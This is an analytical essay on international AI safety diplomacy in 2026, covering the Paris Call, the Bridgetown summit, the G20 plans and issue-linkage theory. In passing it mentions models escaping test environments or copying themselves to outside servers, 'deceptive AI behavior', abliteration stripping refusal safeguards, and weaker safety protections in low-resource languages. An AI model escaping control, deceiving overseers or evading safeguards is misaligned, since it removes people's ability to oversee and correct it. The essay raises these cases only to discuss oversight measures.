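In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the week's appeals but wanted countries to act at once. He called for licences that require developers to show their systems are controllable, and for criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm. He also wanted to halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, and to bar unsafe companies from national markets.

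Excluding companies is the measure the signatories could most easily take without American consent, since they include several large economies. But it would reduce their own access to frontier AI. Governments were worried about losing that access after the American order that cut off two Anthropic models in June, and few would want to give it up voluntarily.

### The Security Council meeting

France used its September presidency of the UN Security Council to call a ministerial briefing for the 23rd. This was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation.

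The Council deals with international peace and security, so France had to explain why the subject belonged there. It argued that AI makes dual-use expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) easier to obtain in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. This argument concerns misuse, although France had called the meeting because of models that acted without anyone telling them to. Misuse is more familiar to diplomats, who have negotiated about weapons for decades.

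ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) described company heads as pleading with the UN to control the technology they were building. Altman spoke in New York, while Amodei and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, took part remotely. Yoshua Bengio also spoke.

Bengio's and Altman's proposals differed in scope. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio named catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power as three major threats. He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to share information about threats. He also said companies should not build systems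 without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.

Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do. The ban would probably be easy to agree on, partly because the Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits developing such weapons by any means. But for the same reason, it would add little unless states also accepted some way to check on each other. The verification systems would be far more useful but also far harder to negotiate.

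The governments' positions appear in Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting. Barrot, who chaired it, said the development of AI had to keep pace with people's ability to understand, evaluate and control its risks, and urged countries to write rules together within the UN. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, called for transparency from companies and better preparation for accidents. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted development and security to be given equal weight, which has been China's position since 2023. Michael Kratsios, representing the United States, said rapid progress was no reason to pause.

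Russia's deputy ambassador argued that reducing the risks meant, above all, ensuring human control over AI. He then said each state should decide on those controls for itself, and that international dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus. A day later in Washington, Xi Jinping also said that AI must always remain under human control. "Human control" is becoming as easy for governments to accept as "safe AI", because they can endorse it without agreeing on which humans should have control or who would check that they do.

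### What Trump and Xi agreed

In his speech to the General Assembly, Donald Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI, but he was willing to discuss it with China. At the end of Xi's visit on 25 September, the White House announced a channel for discussing the risks and benefits of AI, with a follow-up exchange in November. The NYU Center on International Cooperation calls the result a narrow deal on AI incidents.

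The White House also said that the two sides would use Trump's term for AI, "super intelligence". The two governments had not yet agreed on anything to do about the technology.

Neither the channel nor the name requires a government to test, restrict or delay a model. The channel also does not include the countries that signed the Call for Control, or the developing countries that want more access to AI. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it very difficult to "take aggressive action together". Trump had made the point about competition earlier in the month, saying "Whoever wins with AI wins."

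Still, a bilateral channel could matter more than a declaration with many signatures. If an American model escaped into Chinese networks, officials in Beijing would need to find out quickly whether it was an accident or an attack, and they could use the channel to ask even if the two governments disagreed about development or human rights.

### The Paris Call, clause by clause

Emmanuel Macron hosted the next meeting at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 people took part in person or by video, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported beforehand that Macron was inviting European AI specialists through the Global Tech Thinkers initiative.

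The French presidency published the result that evening as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories refer to what "today's discussions" had shown, but the text is so detailed that officials had almost certainly drafted most of it in advance.

It opens with the benefits of advanced AI, which the signatories want to be "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". They aim to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". They then credit earlier work, including the G7's Hiroshima process and its Evian meeting, the Seoul company commitments, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control. They do not mention the summit that Macron himself hosted in February 2025 or the one in New Delhi, the two summits that addressed severe risks least.

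The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It is to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is also to cover risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, though a developer could withhold an embarrassing result by calling it sensitive. Finally, they agree to create a public repository, which could hold test methods and results, but they do not say who will run it or when it will be ready.

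In the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the most important authority is the United States, whose government did not sign. The governments that signed also recognise that their laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

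Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company that already restricts evaluators can therefore probably continue to do so. Developers will also have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. This covers incidents like the one in July, when the OpenAI models were still being tested.

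Anyone can download an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards, for example by abliteration, which disables the part of the model that makes it refuse requests. The developer can't then shut down the copies. The signatories acknowledge that addressing this risk is important, but they also want to preserve the benefits of open models. Mistral AI and Hugging Face both signed, and neither would probably have accepted a ban on open models.

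The third commitment is to share information, report incidents and develop early warning systems. Its firmest part is a promise by governments to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers. On incident reports, the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and exploring whether a new mechanism would help. This is disappointing, because Bengio and Altman both asked for better incident reporting in September, and such reporting would not require anyone to agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

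The Call uses the word "adoption" four times and "loss of control" once. This wording makes it sound broader than it is, because all three of its commitments concern safety. The Bletchley Declaration has a similar structure. The promise of wide availability comes with no computing power, training or money, whereas the Bridgetown summit asked for computing power as well as safety.

The Call for Control was in some ways more demanding than the Paris Call.

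| Subject | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI must stay under human control | A named risk for the common evaluation framework |
| Misuse | No specific mention | Cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |
| Independent evaluation | Wanted for frontier models, alongside mandatory testing | Developers support it "where appropriate" |
| Capability thresholds | A possible institution to convene states when models cross them | No mention |
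| Incident reports | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Existing arrangements to be strengthened |
| Access | Scientific capacity and trusted evaluation for all regions | AI "widely available to all", and evaluation results accessible across regions |

The difference is most likely due to companies having signed the Paris Call. The leaders who launched the Call for Control were asking others to act, which is easier. Governments and companies had signed separate texts at Seoul, but in Paris they signed the same one, so companies had a reason to question every duty in it. In return, governments got promises about shutdown and disclosure from the firms able to carry them out.

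### Counting the signatures

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine. Both pages date the signature to 9 November. The two counts do not conflict, because the Canadian page says that the declaration was open to new endorsements and that its list was being updated.

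The list of companies, by contrast, shrank from ten to nine. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, possibly by oversight. The nine companies on both lists are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The French and Dutch versions of the text include "verification", meaning checks on whether a company or country keeps its promises, among the areas where the participants saw an urgent need for results. The Canadian version leaves it out. The word does not appear in the three commitments, so the difference has little effect on what the participants agreed to do.

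Only the Canadian page lists civil-society signatories. They are Bengio's organisation LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French foreign-policy institute Ifri. Nicolas Miailhe, who signed for AI Safety Connect, had criticised the breadth of the New Delhi summit nine months earlier. The list includes no trade union or consumer group, so the Paris Call shares some of Bletchley's weaknesses in representation.

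Britain's signature is consistent with its stated reasons for refusing the Paris statement in 2025, since the new text has much more on security. France changed its position more than Britain did. Macron now had a text that mentioned loss of control, but nine countries supported it, compared with the 58 named as supporters of the Paris statement.

France invited far fewer governments this time, so the smaller number does not prove that naming severe risks drives governments away. Five of the nine had already signed the Call for Control. The Call's other 15 signatories, including Germany, Kenya and Singapore, were missing from the Dutch government's list, though the text they had signed was stricter in several respects.

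The absence of the largest powers is a more serious weakness. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta had not signed either. A common evaluation framework would therefore leave out Google, one of the strongest developers, and the rapid alert system would have gaps where governments might most need it.

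### An off switch without agreed limits

The French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the Paris Call is too weak. Stanciuc points to the absence of shared risk limits, and the text indeed sets none. It requires developers to be able to shut a model down but does not specify what model behavior should trigger a shutdown. If a company found during training that a model had copied itself to an outside server, one developer might stop training at once while another might delete the copy and continue, and both could say that they had kept their promise.

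The Seoul commitments were stronger on this point because they at least required each company to set its own limits. The Paris Call builds on them but does not repeat the promise to stop.

CeSIA is right that the Call needed something like a date for governments' next attempt to agree on thresholds, or a few limits that need little measurement, such as pausing a training run after a model escapes its test environment. Defenders of the Call could reply, with some justification, that shared limits require shared measurements, which the first commitment is meant to provide. But governments could have taken either step without waiting for those measurements.

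### Britain's plan for the G20 in 2027

The British government wants to take these questions to the G20, which brings together 19 countries, including the United States and China, as well as the European Union and the African Union. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Politico, reported on 22 September that Britain's prime minister was presenting the country as an honest broker for a global agreement. In his speech to the General Assembly, Burnham promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency.

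Burnham wanted common principles and standards to ensure the transparency and access needed to prepare for risks, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). "Access" seems to mean something different here than it did in New Delhi. Burnham linked it to preparedness and safe development, which suggests access to information about the models, and perhaps to the models themselves for testing. Delegations from developing countries may well read it as a promise of computing power.

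By the end of November the plan was called the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists its main elements as human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. All three are close to the Call for Control and the Paris Call, so British negotiators can reuse wording that some G20 members have already accepted.

Eight of the 19 countries were on the first list for the Call for Control or the Dutch list for the Paris Call: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. The other 11 include the United States, China, India, Brazil and Russia. Britain could choose both the subject and the guests at Bletchley, but in the G20 it can choose only the subject. The G20's members are fixed and usually adopt declarations by consensus, so the United States or China could block the compact or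 reduce it to a sentence about human control.

Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("'Coalition of the Willing' for AI", 2026), relaying Politico, lists the plan's obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. If the G20 can't agree, Britain could publish the compact with the countries that support it, but the result would be another declaration like the Paris Call, without the two governments Britain had gone to the G20 to reach.

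The choice of forum also affects British law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government intends to seek international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation, despite pressure from MPs for stronger oversight at home. Common rules would be easier for companies to follow and harder to avoid by moving abroad. But Britain could require incident reports from developers operating in the country without the G20's agreement, and doing so first would strengthen its case in the negotiations.

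## Bridgetown, November 2026: a safety summit that also asked for computing power

Barbados and the United Nations held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, two weeks after the Paris Call. The word "safety" returned to a summit's title three years after Bletchley. Participants also asked for computing power for developing countries, a subject that Britain had not put on the Bletchley agenda.

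António Guterres had spent the autumn asking for cooperation on AI risks. On 23 September he warned against "a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). He added that nobody could ignore the fear among people at the forefront of the technology that it was advancing faster than their understanding of its risks.

His envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, wanted to use the momentum from that month's General Assembly. He also pointed to support for the autumn's two declarations in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News preview. By 20 November the Call for Control had grown from 20 countries to 32, and the Paris Call from nine to 17. This growth suggests that naming loss of control does not deter governments, at least while the texts require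 so little of them.

Gill's other reason was that many countries cannot test models developed elsewhere or prepare for incidents such as cybersecurity breaches. He cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

### A UN summit that the members did not negotiate

Barbados and the UN appear to have set the programme themselves, as the hosts of the AI summits do. Other member states had spent months negotiating the subjects of the Global Dialogue, but they had no such control over Bridgetown's. The UN probably supplied most of the agenda, since the main item was Guterres's proposal for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. The hosts also had little time to consult anyone. Nationnews' *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026) appeared on 31 October, just over three weeks before the meeting,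 whereas France's working groups had begun more than six months before the Paris summit.

Before the summit, UN News said about 150 people would attend, in person or online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, AI executives, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the UN's scientific panel. The United States was sending a senior diplomat, and the organisers also expected Chinese experts. UN News did not say how the hosts had chosen the participants, but attendance seems to have been by invitation rather than open registration. Xinhua's Chinese-language report put the final attendance at more than 250, from government bodies, technology companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society.

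The hosts had announced that their main aims were to open discussion of the framework and to narrow the gap between the risks and countries' ability to handle them. The programme reflected both, with a roundtable on access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. The hosts had excluded military uses of AI, but Guterres condemned autonomous weapons, as he had at the Global Dialogue in Geneva.

They had also planned only calls to action and pledges, not a negotiated outcome. This made the summit easier to finish in a day, but it also makes the resulting document weak evidence of what any government would accept, including the American and Chinese governments.

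### What the Call asks for, and what the two leaders added

The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the Call asked for more investment in the Global South's AI capacity, from foundations and financial institutions as well as from governments and companies. The article attributes several other requests to participants, and these may also be in the Call. Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, went further in their own remarks.

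| Subject | The Call and the participants | Guterres | Mottley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of frontier models | Participants urged support for an international initiative | Models must not develop faster than the capacity to control their safety | Reported the participants' request |
| Testing and oversight | Participants wanted stronger institutions for managing risks, particularly in the Global South | Common approaches to testing, and independent evaluation of advanced models | Every country should be able to test AI on its own terms |
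| Incident reporting | No specific request reported | More openness about serious incidents and near misses | No specific request reported |
| Liability | No specific request reported | A general warning about "power without responsibility" | A developer should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank |
| Investment in capacity | The Call asks public and private funders to invest more | A Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building | Every country should be able to build and use AI on its own terms |
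| Shared computing power | Participants proposed regional pools of processors | No specific request reported | No specific request reported |

Guterres also told reporters that "we are issuing a call from Bridgetown" for states to begin discussing the framework, so the Call probably includes that request. But a government could support everything Xinhua attributes to the Call or its participants without accepting that developers should pay for the damage their agents do.

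The pools would consist of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. Several countries would share each pool instead of buying their own chips, and governments, businesses and philanthropies would work together to give every country a basic level of computing power. This is more specific than the New Delhi charter on access to AI resources, but Xinhua mentions no size, location or date for the pools. Someone would also have to decide whose projects ran first.

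### Mottley's case for joining safety to inclusion

Mottley argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable in the use and regulation of AI, because a state that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. Gill's observation that a couple of places develop the models but "the risk can travel anywhere" supports her argument. If a Barbadian hospital buys a faulty diagnostic system, officials in Bridgetown need to be able to find the fault and stop the hospital from using it, because a regulator in California has no duty to do this for them.

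She also complained that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. Sebastian Bastian, a minister in the Bahamas, had made a similar argument in The Tribune in September (*Bastian*, 2026). He wanted small island states included in global AI projects from the start, and warned that access to the technology would mean little if they could not use and sustain it.

The argument is convincing as a reason for countries to develop the skills and institutions they need to oversee AI, but less so as a reason for every country to build AI, which Mottley also wanted. Most countries regulate aircraft and medicines they do not make, often by relying on tests done elsewhere and adding their own checks. Building models may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as jobs or the survival of a language.

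Computing power is only partly a safety issue. A Caribbean testing centre would need some processors to run and examine an open-weight model, so a shared pool could help with safety. But the pool could also be used entirely for other purposes, such as tourism chatbots. It makes sense to call it a safety measure only if its owners reserve part of it for testing.

Capacity also offers only limited protection. Even an excellent Barbadian regulator could not stop a model from escaping during training in another country. For that risk, Barbados depends on the developer and its home government, so it needs influence over them more than it needs equipment.

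### A kill switch for the buyer

Mottley was asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a frontier developer's models in an emergency. She agreed and said this had to be "a condition of the sale" (allAfrica, 2026).

Most customers use frontier models over the internet, and the models run in data centres owned by the developer or a cloud company. A contract could therefore require the supplier to close all Barbadian accounts when the government asked. It could also give a ministry the means to block the service directly, which would be safer if the supplier was slow or refused. The American government had shown in June, with its order to Anthropic, that it could switch off services abroad, and Mottley wanted the buyer to have that power too.

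The switch would work best against a product that people in Barbados were using, such as a banking assistant that had started approving fraudulent payments. It would do little against an agent that broke into a Barbadian bank from abroad. The bank might never have bought anything from that agent's developer, in which case the government would have had no sale to attach a condition to. The switch also would not work on downloaded copies of open-weight models.

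Liability is better suited to the case of the hacked bank, where Mottley agreed that the developer should have to pay. A developer that expected to pay for break-ins would have a reason to contain its agents, wherever they were running. But a Barbadian court might struggle to collect from a company with no assets in the country, and the bank would first have to prove whose agent had attacked it.

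Barbados also has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could refuse its terms and lose little revenue. Small states would have more influence if they negotiated together. In a video message to the summit, Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the Paris Call's principles to get access to markets. He could make that threat more credibly than Mottley if the rest of the European Union supported him. The Paris Call has no penalty for companies that ignore it, and this condition would add one, although the call's vague duties would be hard to enforce.

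A government with a kill switch would still have to recognise an emergency early enough for the switch to help, and it would need a plan for the clinics and offices that had come to depend on the service. This is the best support for Mottley's wider point, because the legal right to switch off a model does little for a state that has nobody to judge when to do so.

### Testing in local languages

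The UN's scientific panel released a brief on capacity building the day before the summit. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found large gaps in how well AI performs in many underrepresented languages. Users can also get past a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. UN News mentioned African languages and Caribbean creoles among those affected.

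Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, reports that the panel advises testing models in local languages and dialects before public services use them. This takes fairly few resources. Native speakers write or check questions and requests, and testers put them to the model. In Barbados, for example, testers could ask a health chatbot about a child's fever in Bajan, the local creole, and then see whether it refused a request in Bajan for help with fraud that it would refuse in standard English.

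Like the exercise that the network of AI institutes ran in ten languages, these tests help with both inclusion and safety. A developer in another country may have no reason to run them for a language with so few speakers.

But a lack of money and skills does not fully explain why governments fail to test. Boechat cites OECD figures showing that 83% of member countries have bodies responsible for AI in the public sector, while only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment. Most OECD countries are rich, and if they have the institutions but still do not require these assessments, investment alone is unlikely to produce them in poorer countries.

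The brief also complicates the request for processors. The panel said countries could use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own, and that frontier models were not the only route to AI capacity. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel identified data and the rules for managing it as the investment with the most potential for reuse and the one that currently gets the least money. A country can adapt an open language model at modest cost with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. The panel still counted suitable computing power among the necessary investments, so it did not contradict the summit's participants. But a funder who had read the brief might pay for Bajan recordings and people to label them before buying chips.

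### Which requests would reduce the risk of losing control

Independent evaluation of advanced models would probably do the most for safety, provided that evaluators saw a model before release and someone could delay the release based on their findings. Guterres asked for evaluation and oversight but did not specify a power to delay releases. The initiative on human control has the most direct aim, but its effect depends on what governments agree to under that name.

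Reporting incidents and near misses is the most practical of the requests. If one laboratory found that a model had tried to leave its test environment, others could check for the same behaviour in their own models. Near misses are particularly useful to report because nobody has yet been harmed, but they are also easy for a company to keep quiet. Governments could begin with a shared form and a short list of which events to report.

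Liability would give developers a financial reason to be careful, but it is a poor remedy for a disaster too large for any company to pay for. The kill switch could limit the damage from a service that misbehaved but would not stop a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

The remaining requests mostly address other harms. Tests in local languages would reduce misuse and unreliable advice. Investment and shared processors would reduce inequality and dependence on foreign suppliers. They would affect loss of control only if some of the money paid for evaluators and incident response teams. Guterres also worried about power moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons". Better-equipped governments might resist that more easily, but the companies selling them the equipment could also gain power.

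Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the summit that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", but that it needed to spread more quickly, particularly in the Global South. These positions are compatible if developers build stronger models more slowly while more people use the existing ones. But Microsoft sells AI services, so Smith's support for wider use is less informative than his admission about safety.

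### Different accounts of the main message

Finland had helped launch the narrow Call for Control, but its transport and communications ministry described Bridgetown in broad terms. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*, the ministry said the main message was that development should be human-centred and well governed, with more attention to sharing the benefits evenly. The minister, Lulu Ranne, also said the summit had heeded the Call for Control. Finland could therefore claim progress on the Call while endorsing the wider agenda.

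Xinhua's Chinese-language report began with countries' unequal ability to manage AI risks and Guterres's warning that AI must not deepen inequality. It included the framework, Mottley's argument and the request for investment, but left out the initiative to keep frontier models under human control, which Xinhua's English report mentioned. The difference may be due to space or to two reporters' choices, but the Chinese version fits Beijing's preference for an agenda centred on capacity building.

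Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, had stressed a different danger before the summit. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he pointed to "growing evidence of deceptive AI behavior" and warned that capabilities were outpacing science and governments' ability to adapt. Someone with his concerns would probably judge Bridgetown by whether it led to independent checks on frontier models, and treat processor pools as secondary.

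Asked what people should remember, Guterres tried to convey both messages. He said first that AI models must not evolve faster than the capacity to control their safety, and then that AI had to reduce inequality.

Some Barbadians had more immediate concerns than the UN or the safety researchers. In *Do they really think Skynet is coming?* (Barbados Today, 2026), the columnist Robert Chase took developers' warnings seriously but wrote that his own thoughts were "closer to home".

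### A framework within a year

Guterres asked member states to "develop within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The call he described to reporters at the close was weaker because states had only to begin discussions, which a government could do by attending one meeting.

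The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation of advanced models. It would also support countries that could not manage these alone. Gill said it was neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. That should make it easier to accept, but it is unclear what the independent overseers could do if a developer refused them access.

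No government appears to have publicly taken up the request by early December, though twelve days is too short to call it a failure. The timetable was always ambitious, since UN members had taken nearly as long just to settle the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue. The AFP report in The Express Tribune called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. The US government had already chosen another approach in September, when American technology executives accepted an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

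Supporters could take the proposal to the next Global Dialogue, whose co-chairs could include common testing methods and incident reports among its priority areas. Barbados or another state could also sponsor a General Assembly resolution. Guterres is about to leave office, so he will not be there to press for either. He planned to advise his successor, whom the UN had not yet selected, that humanity needed to control AI properly to "maintain control of our world".

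## Narrow or broad agendas: the arguments and the precedents

A two-day summit has perhaps 12 hours of formal sessions. If delegates spend all of that time on frontier models, they may get as far as discussing which test results should delay a release. If they divide the time among five themes, each gets less than two and a half hours, and opening statements will take up much of that.

### The case for a narrow agenda

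Besides saving time, a narrow agenda should produce clearer commitments. Before the Paris summit, Dennis and colleagues recommended narrowing the talks to a few achievable commitments, and suggested that securing what companies had already promised might matter more than seeking new promises. Promises about a single subject are also easier to check than a promise such as making AI inclusive.

The agenda also affects who attends. Someone who can tell whether a model hid its abilities during a test is rarely the right person to advise on retraining workers. Velasco and colleagues warn that a wider scope would bring in many more technology companies and draw the series into other disputes, such as how to govern social media.

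Urgency also matters. Hendrix (2026), in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, opened a panel discussion in September by reading out recent headlines, including reports that Iran had used an Anthropic model to target American warships and that more AI researchers were warning of extinction. Less than three years passed between the Bletchley summit and the break-in at Hugging Face, so rules that take a forum a decade to agree on may come too late.

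Urgency is a good reason to put severe risks first, but it supports a narrow agenda only if narrow meetings get results faster. The record is mixed, since governments have still not set the risk thresholds that ministers at Seoul planned. Most of these forums exclude military AI, the subject of the headline about warships, so their agendas may be too narrow even for people who care only about severe risks.

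### The case for a broad agenda

Supporters of a broad agenda first appeal to legitimacy, since people everywhere will live with the consequences of AI. The Elders want a more inclusive global dialogue and call the United Nations' role essential. Velasco and colleagues accept that a small group of leading countries would probably lose some legitimacy, although they think it could agree on more.

A second argument is that AI is already harming people. The Elders call for urgent action on peace and security, the rule of law and human rights, and environmental sustainability. Their examples include the premature use of commercial AI in weapons, mass surveillance, and data centres that deplete water in drought-affected regions. The use of AI in weapons falls outside most existing broad agendas too.

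Some present harms can be addressed without an international meeting. On Hendrix's panel, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations described a data centre in Memphis that had caused serious problems for nearby residents. Duffy blamed officials for rushing the permits and pointed out that rules to protect residents already existed. A local official who enforced those rules would have helped the residents more than an international declaration.

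The most practical argument for a broad agenda is that poorer states need a reason to attend. A minister from a country with no frontier developer and few computers can do little at a meeting on release thresholds, but may be willing to attend one that offers help with skills and computing power. Mia Mottley went further in Bridgetown, arguing that safety and inclusion are inseparable.

Some people have supported both sides. Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese AI researcher Yi Zeng signed The Elders' call to broaden AI safety and also co-wrote the memo by Velasco and colleagues, although the memo notes that its co-authors do not all agree with every recommendation. A person can consistently want governments to address many harms and to reserve one forum for the most capable systems. Keeping that forum narrow is harder when it needs the consent of a country that cares more about something else.

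### Adding and subtracting issues

Negotiation theorists have studied this problem as issue linkage. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, points out that the issues and parties in a negotiation are often a matter of choice, and that changing them can decide the outcome. Adding an issue can create a zone of possible agreement, meaning a set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. It can also shrink or destroy that zone, or let a powerful party extract gains at the others' expense. Removing an issue can have any of these effects.

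Adding parties works similarly. Suppose a business of uncertain value is worth 100 on average. Its owner would sell for 95, but the only buyer is more cautious and would pay no more than 90, so they cannot agree on a price. Under Sebenius's assumptions, four equally cautious buyers who each took a quarter would together pay up to 97.5, because sharing the risk would reduce the discount they wanted from 10 to 2.5. Several small states might likewise share the cost of an AI testing centre that none would risk paying for alone.

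An invented example shows how linkage can work under the consensus rule. A leading AI state, a middle power and a developing state are negotiating. The numbers are each state's expected gains or losses compared with having no agreement, and a state blocks any text that would leave it worse off.

| Proposal | Leading AI state | Middle power | Developing state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rules for frontier models | +2 | +3 | −1 | The developing state blocks |
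| Capacity fund | −1 | −1 | +4 | The other two block |
| Testing rules and fund | +1 | +2 | +3 | All three accept |
| Testing rules, fund and binding global oversight | −2 | +3 | +4 | The leading AI state blocks |

The developing state loses from the testing rules because, for example, they delay its access to new models and it has no laboratory to run the tests. The richer states lose from the fund because they pay for it. Each proposal would fail on its own, but the two together leave every state better off. A chair who insisted on a narrow agenda would therefore get no testing rules.

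The last row shows the danger of adding too much. Binding oversight is worth −3 to the leading AI state and +1 to each of the others. Adding it turns the leading state's gain of 1 into a loss of 2, so that state would reject the package and all three would lose the testing rules and the fund as well. The other two could in principle compensate the leading state, since they would gain 7 between them. But the three states' combined gain would then be 5, compared with 6 without the oversight, so they would do better to leave it out.

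A package can also pass when parts of it are unfair. Suppose the leading AI state drops the oversight and demands a promise that nobody will tax its companies, worth +2 to it and −1 to each of the others. The totals become +3, +1 and +2. All three still accept, although the other two are worse off than with only the testing rules and the fund. Sebenius warns about this kind of one-sided gain, and a host or a major power is well placed to obtain it.

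### What the example assumes

The argument for linking issues depends on the consensus rule. If the leading AI state and the middle power could sign the testing rules without the developing state, they would not need to offer it a fund. At the AI summits, each government decides for itself whether to endorse a text, so a developing country has no veto. Supporters of a broad agenda at the summits therefore have to rely more on legitimacy and on the practical value of having more countries present.

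The numbers must also represent real gains and losses. If testing is voluntary and the fund has no budget, every number is close to zero and the package passes easily. The New Delhi declaration was closer to this than to successful linkage, because nobody had to give anything up.

Real negotiators don't know what the others stand to gain or lose, and a state may exaggerate its losses to get more. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with each added issue. Three proposals can be combined in seven ways, while the seven subjects of the UN's Global Dialogue can be combined in 127. Sebenius writes that adding an issue may not work as planned, for reasons that include unforeseen connections between issues, the cost of negotiating and the need for information.

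*A Strategic Theory of Regime Integration and Separation* (Johnson and Urpelainen, 2012) argues that states combine two areas of cooperation when progress in one would harm the other, and that a benefit to the other is not enough reason. The paper tests this theory on environmental agreements, so it may not apply to AI. If it does, governments have most reason to discuss safety and access together when a precaution cuts off countries' access, as the American order to Anthropic did in June 2026. Testing chatbots in local languages helps both safety and inclusion, but two separate bodies could do it without interfering with each other.

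In the Law of the Sea negotiations, a broad conference settled a question that two narrower ones had not. At conferences in 1958 and 1960, governments failed to agree on how far a country's territorial waters should extend. United Nations (2014) explains that the third conference treated the problems of the oceans as interrelated and adopted the idea of a package deal. The resulting convention of 1982 set the width of territorial waters at 12 nautical miles.

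But the Law of the Sea convention took most of a decade to negotiate. A blog post, *Sebenius on climate change* (2011), quotes a 1991 article in which Sebenius blamed the delay on four features: nearly universal participation, consensus, a comprehensive agenda and a single package. The convention came into force only in 1994. Digeser's *The United States and the Law of the Sea Treaty* reports that the United States decided to abide by its terms but has never ratified it. A similar delay would do far more harm with AI, since negotiators would be writing rules for models that had been obsolete for years.

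### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: restraint in exchange for technology

The 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is the best-known example of a security agreement with a broad bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, they could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes under inspection, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

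The bargain helped attract nearly every country, although India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. Alliances and the cost of building a bomb also held the number down, but so many governments probably wouldn't have signed a treaty that only required them to give something up.

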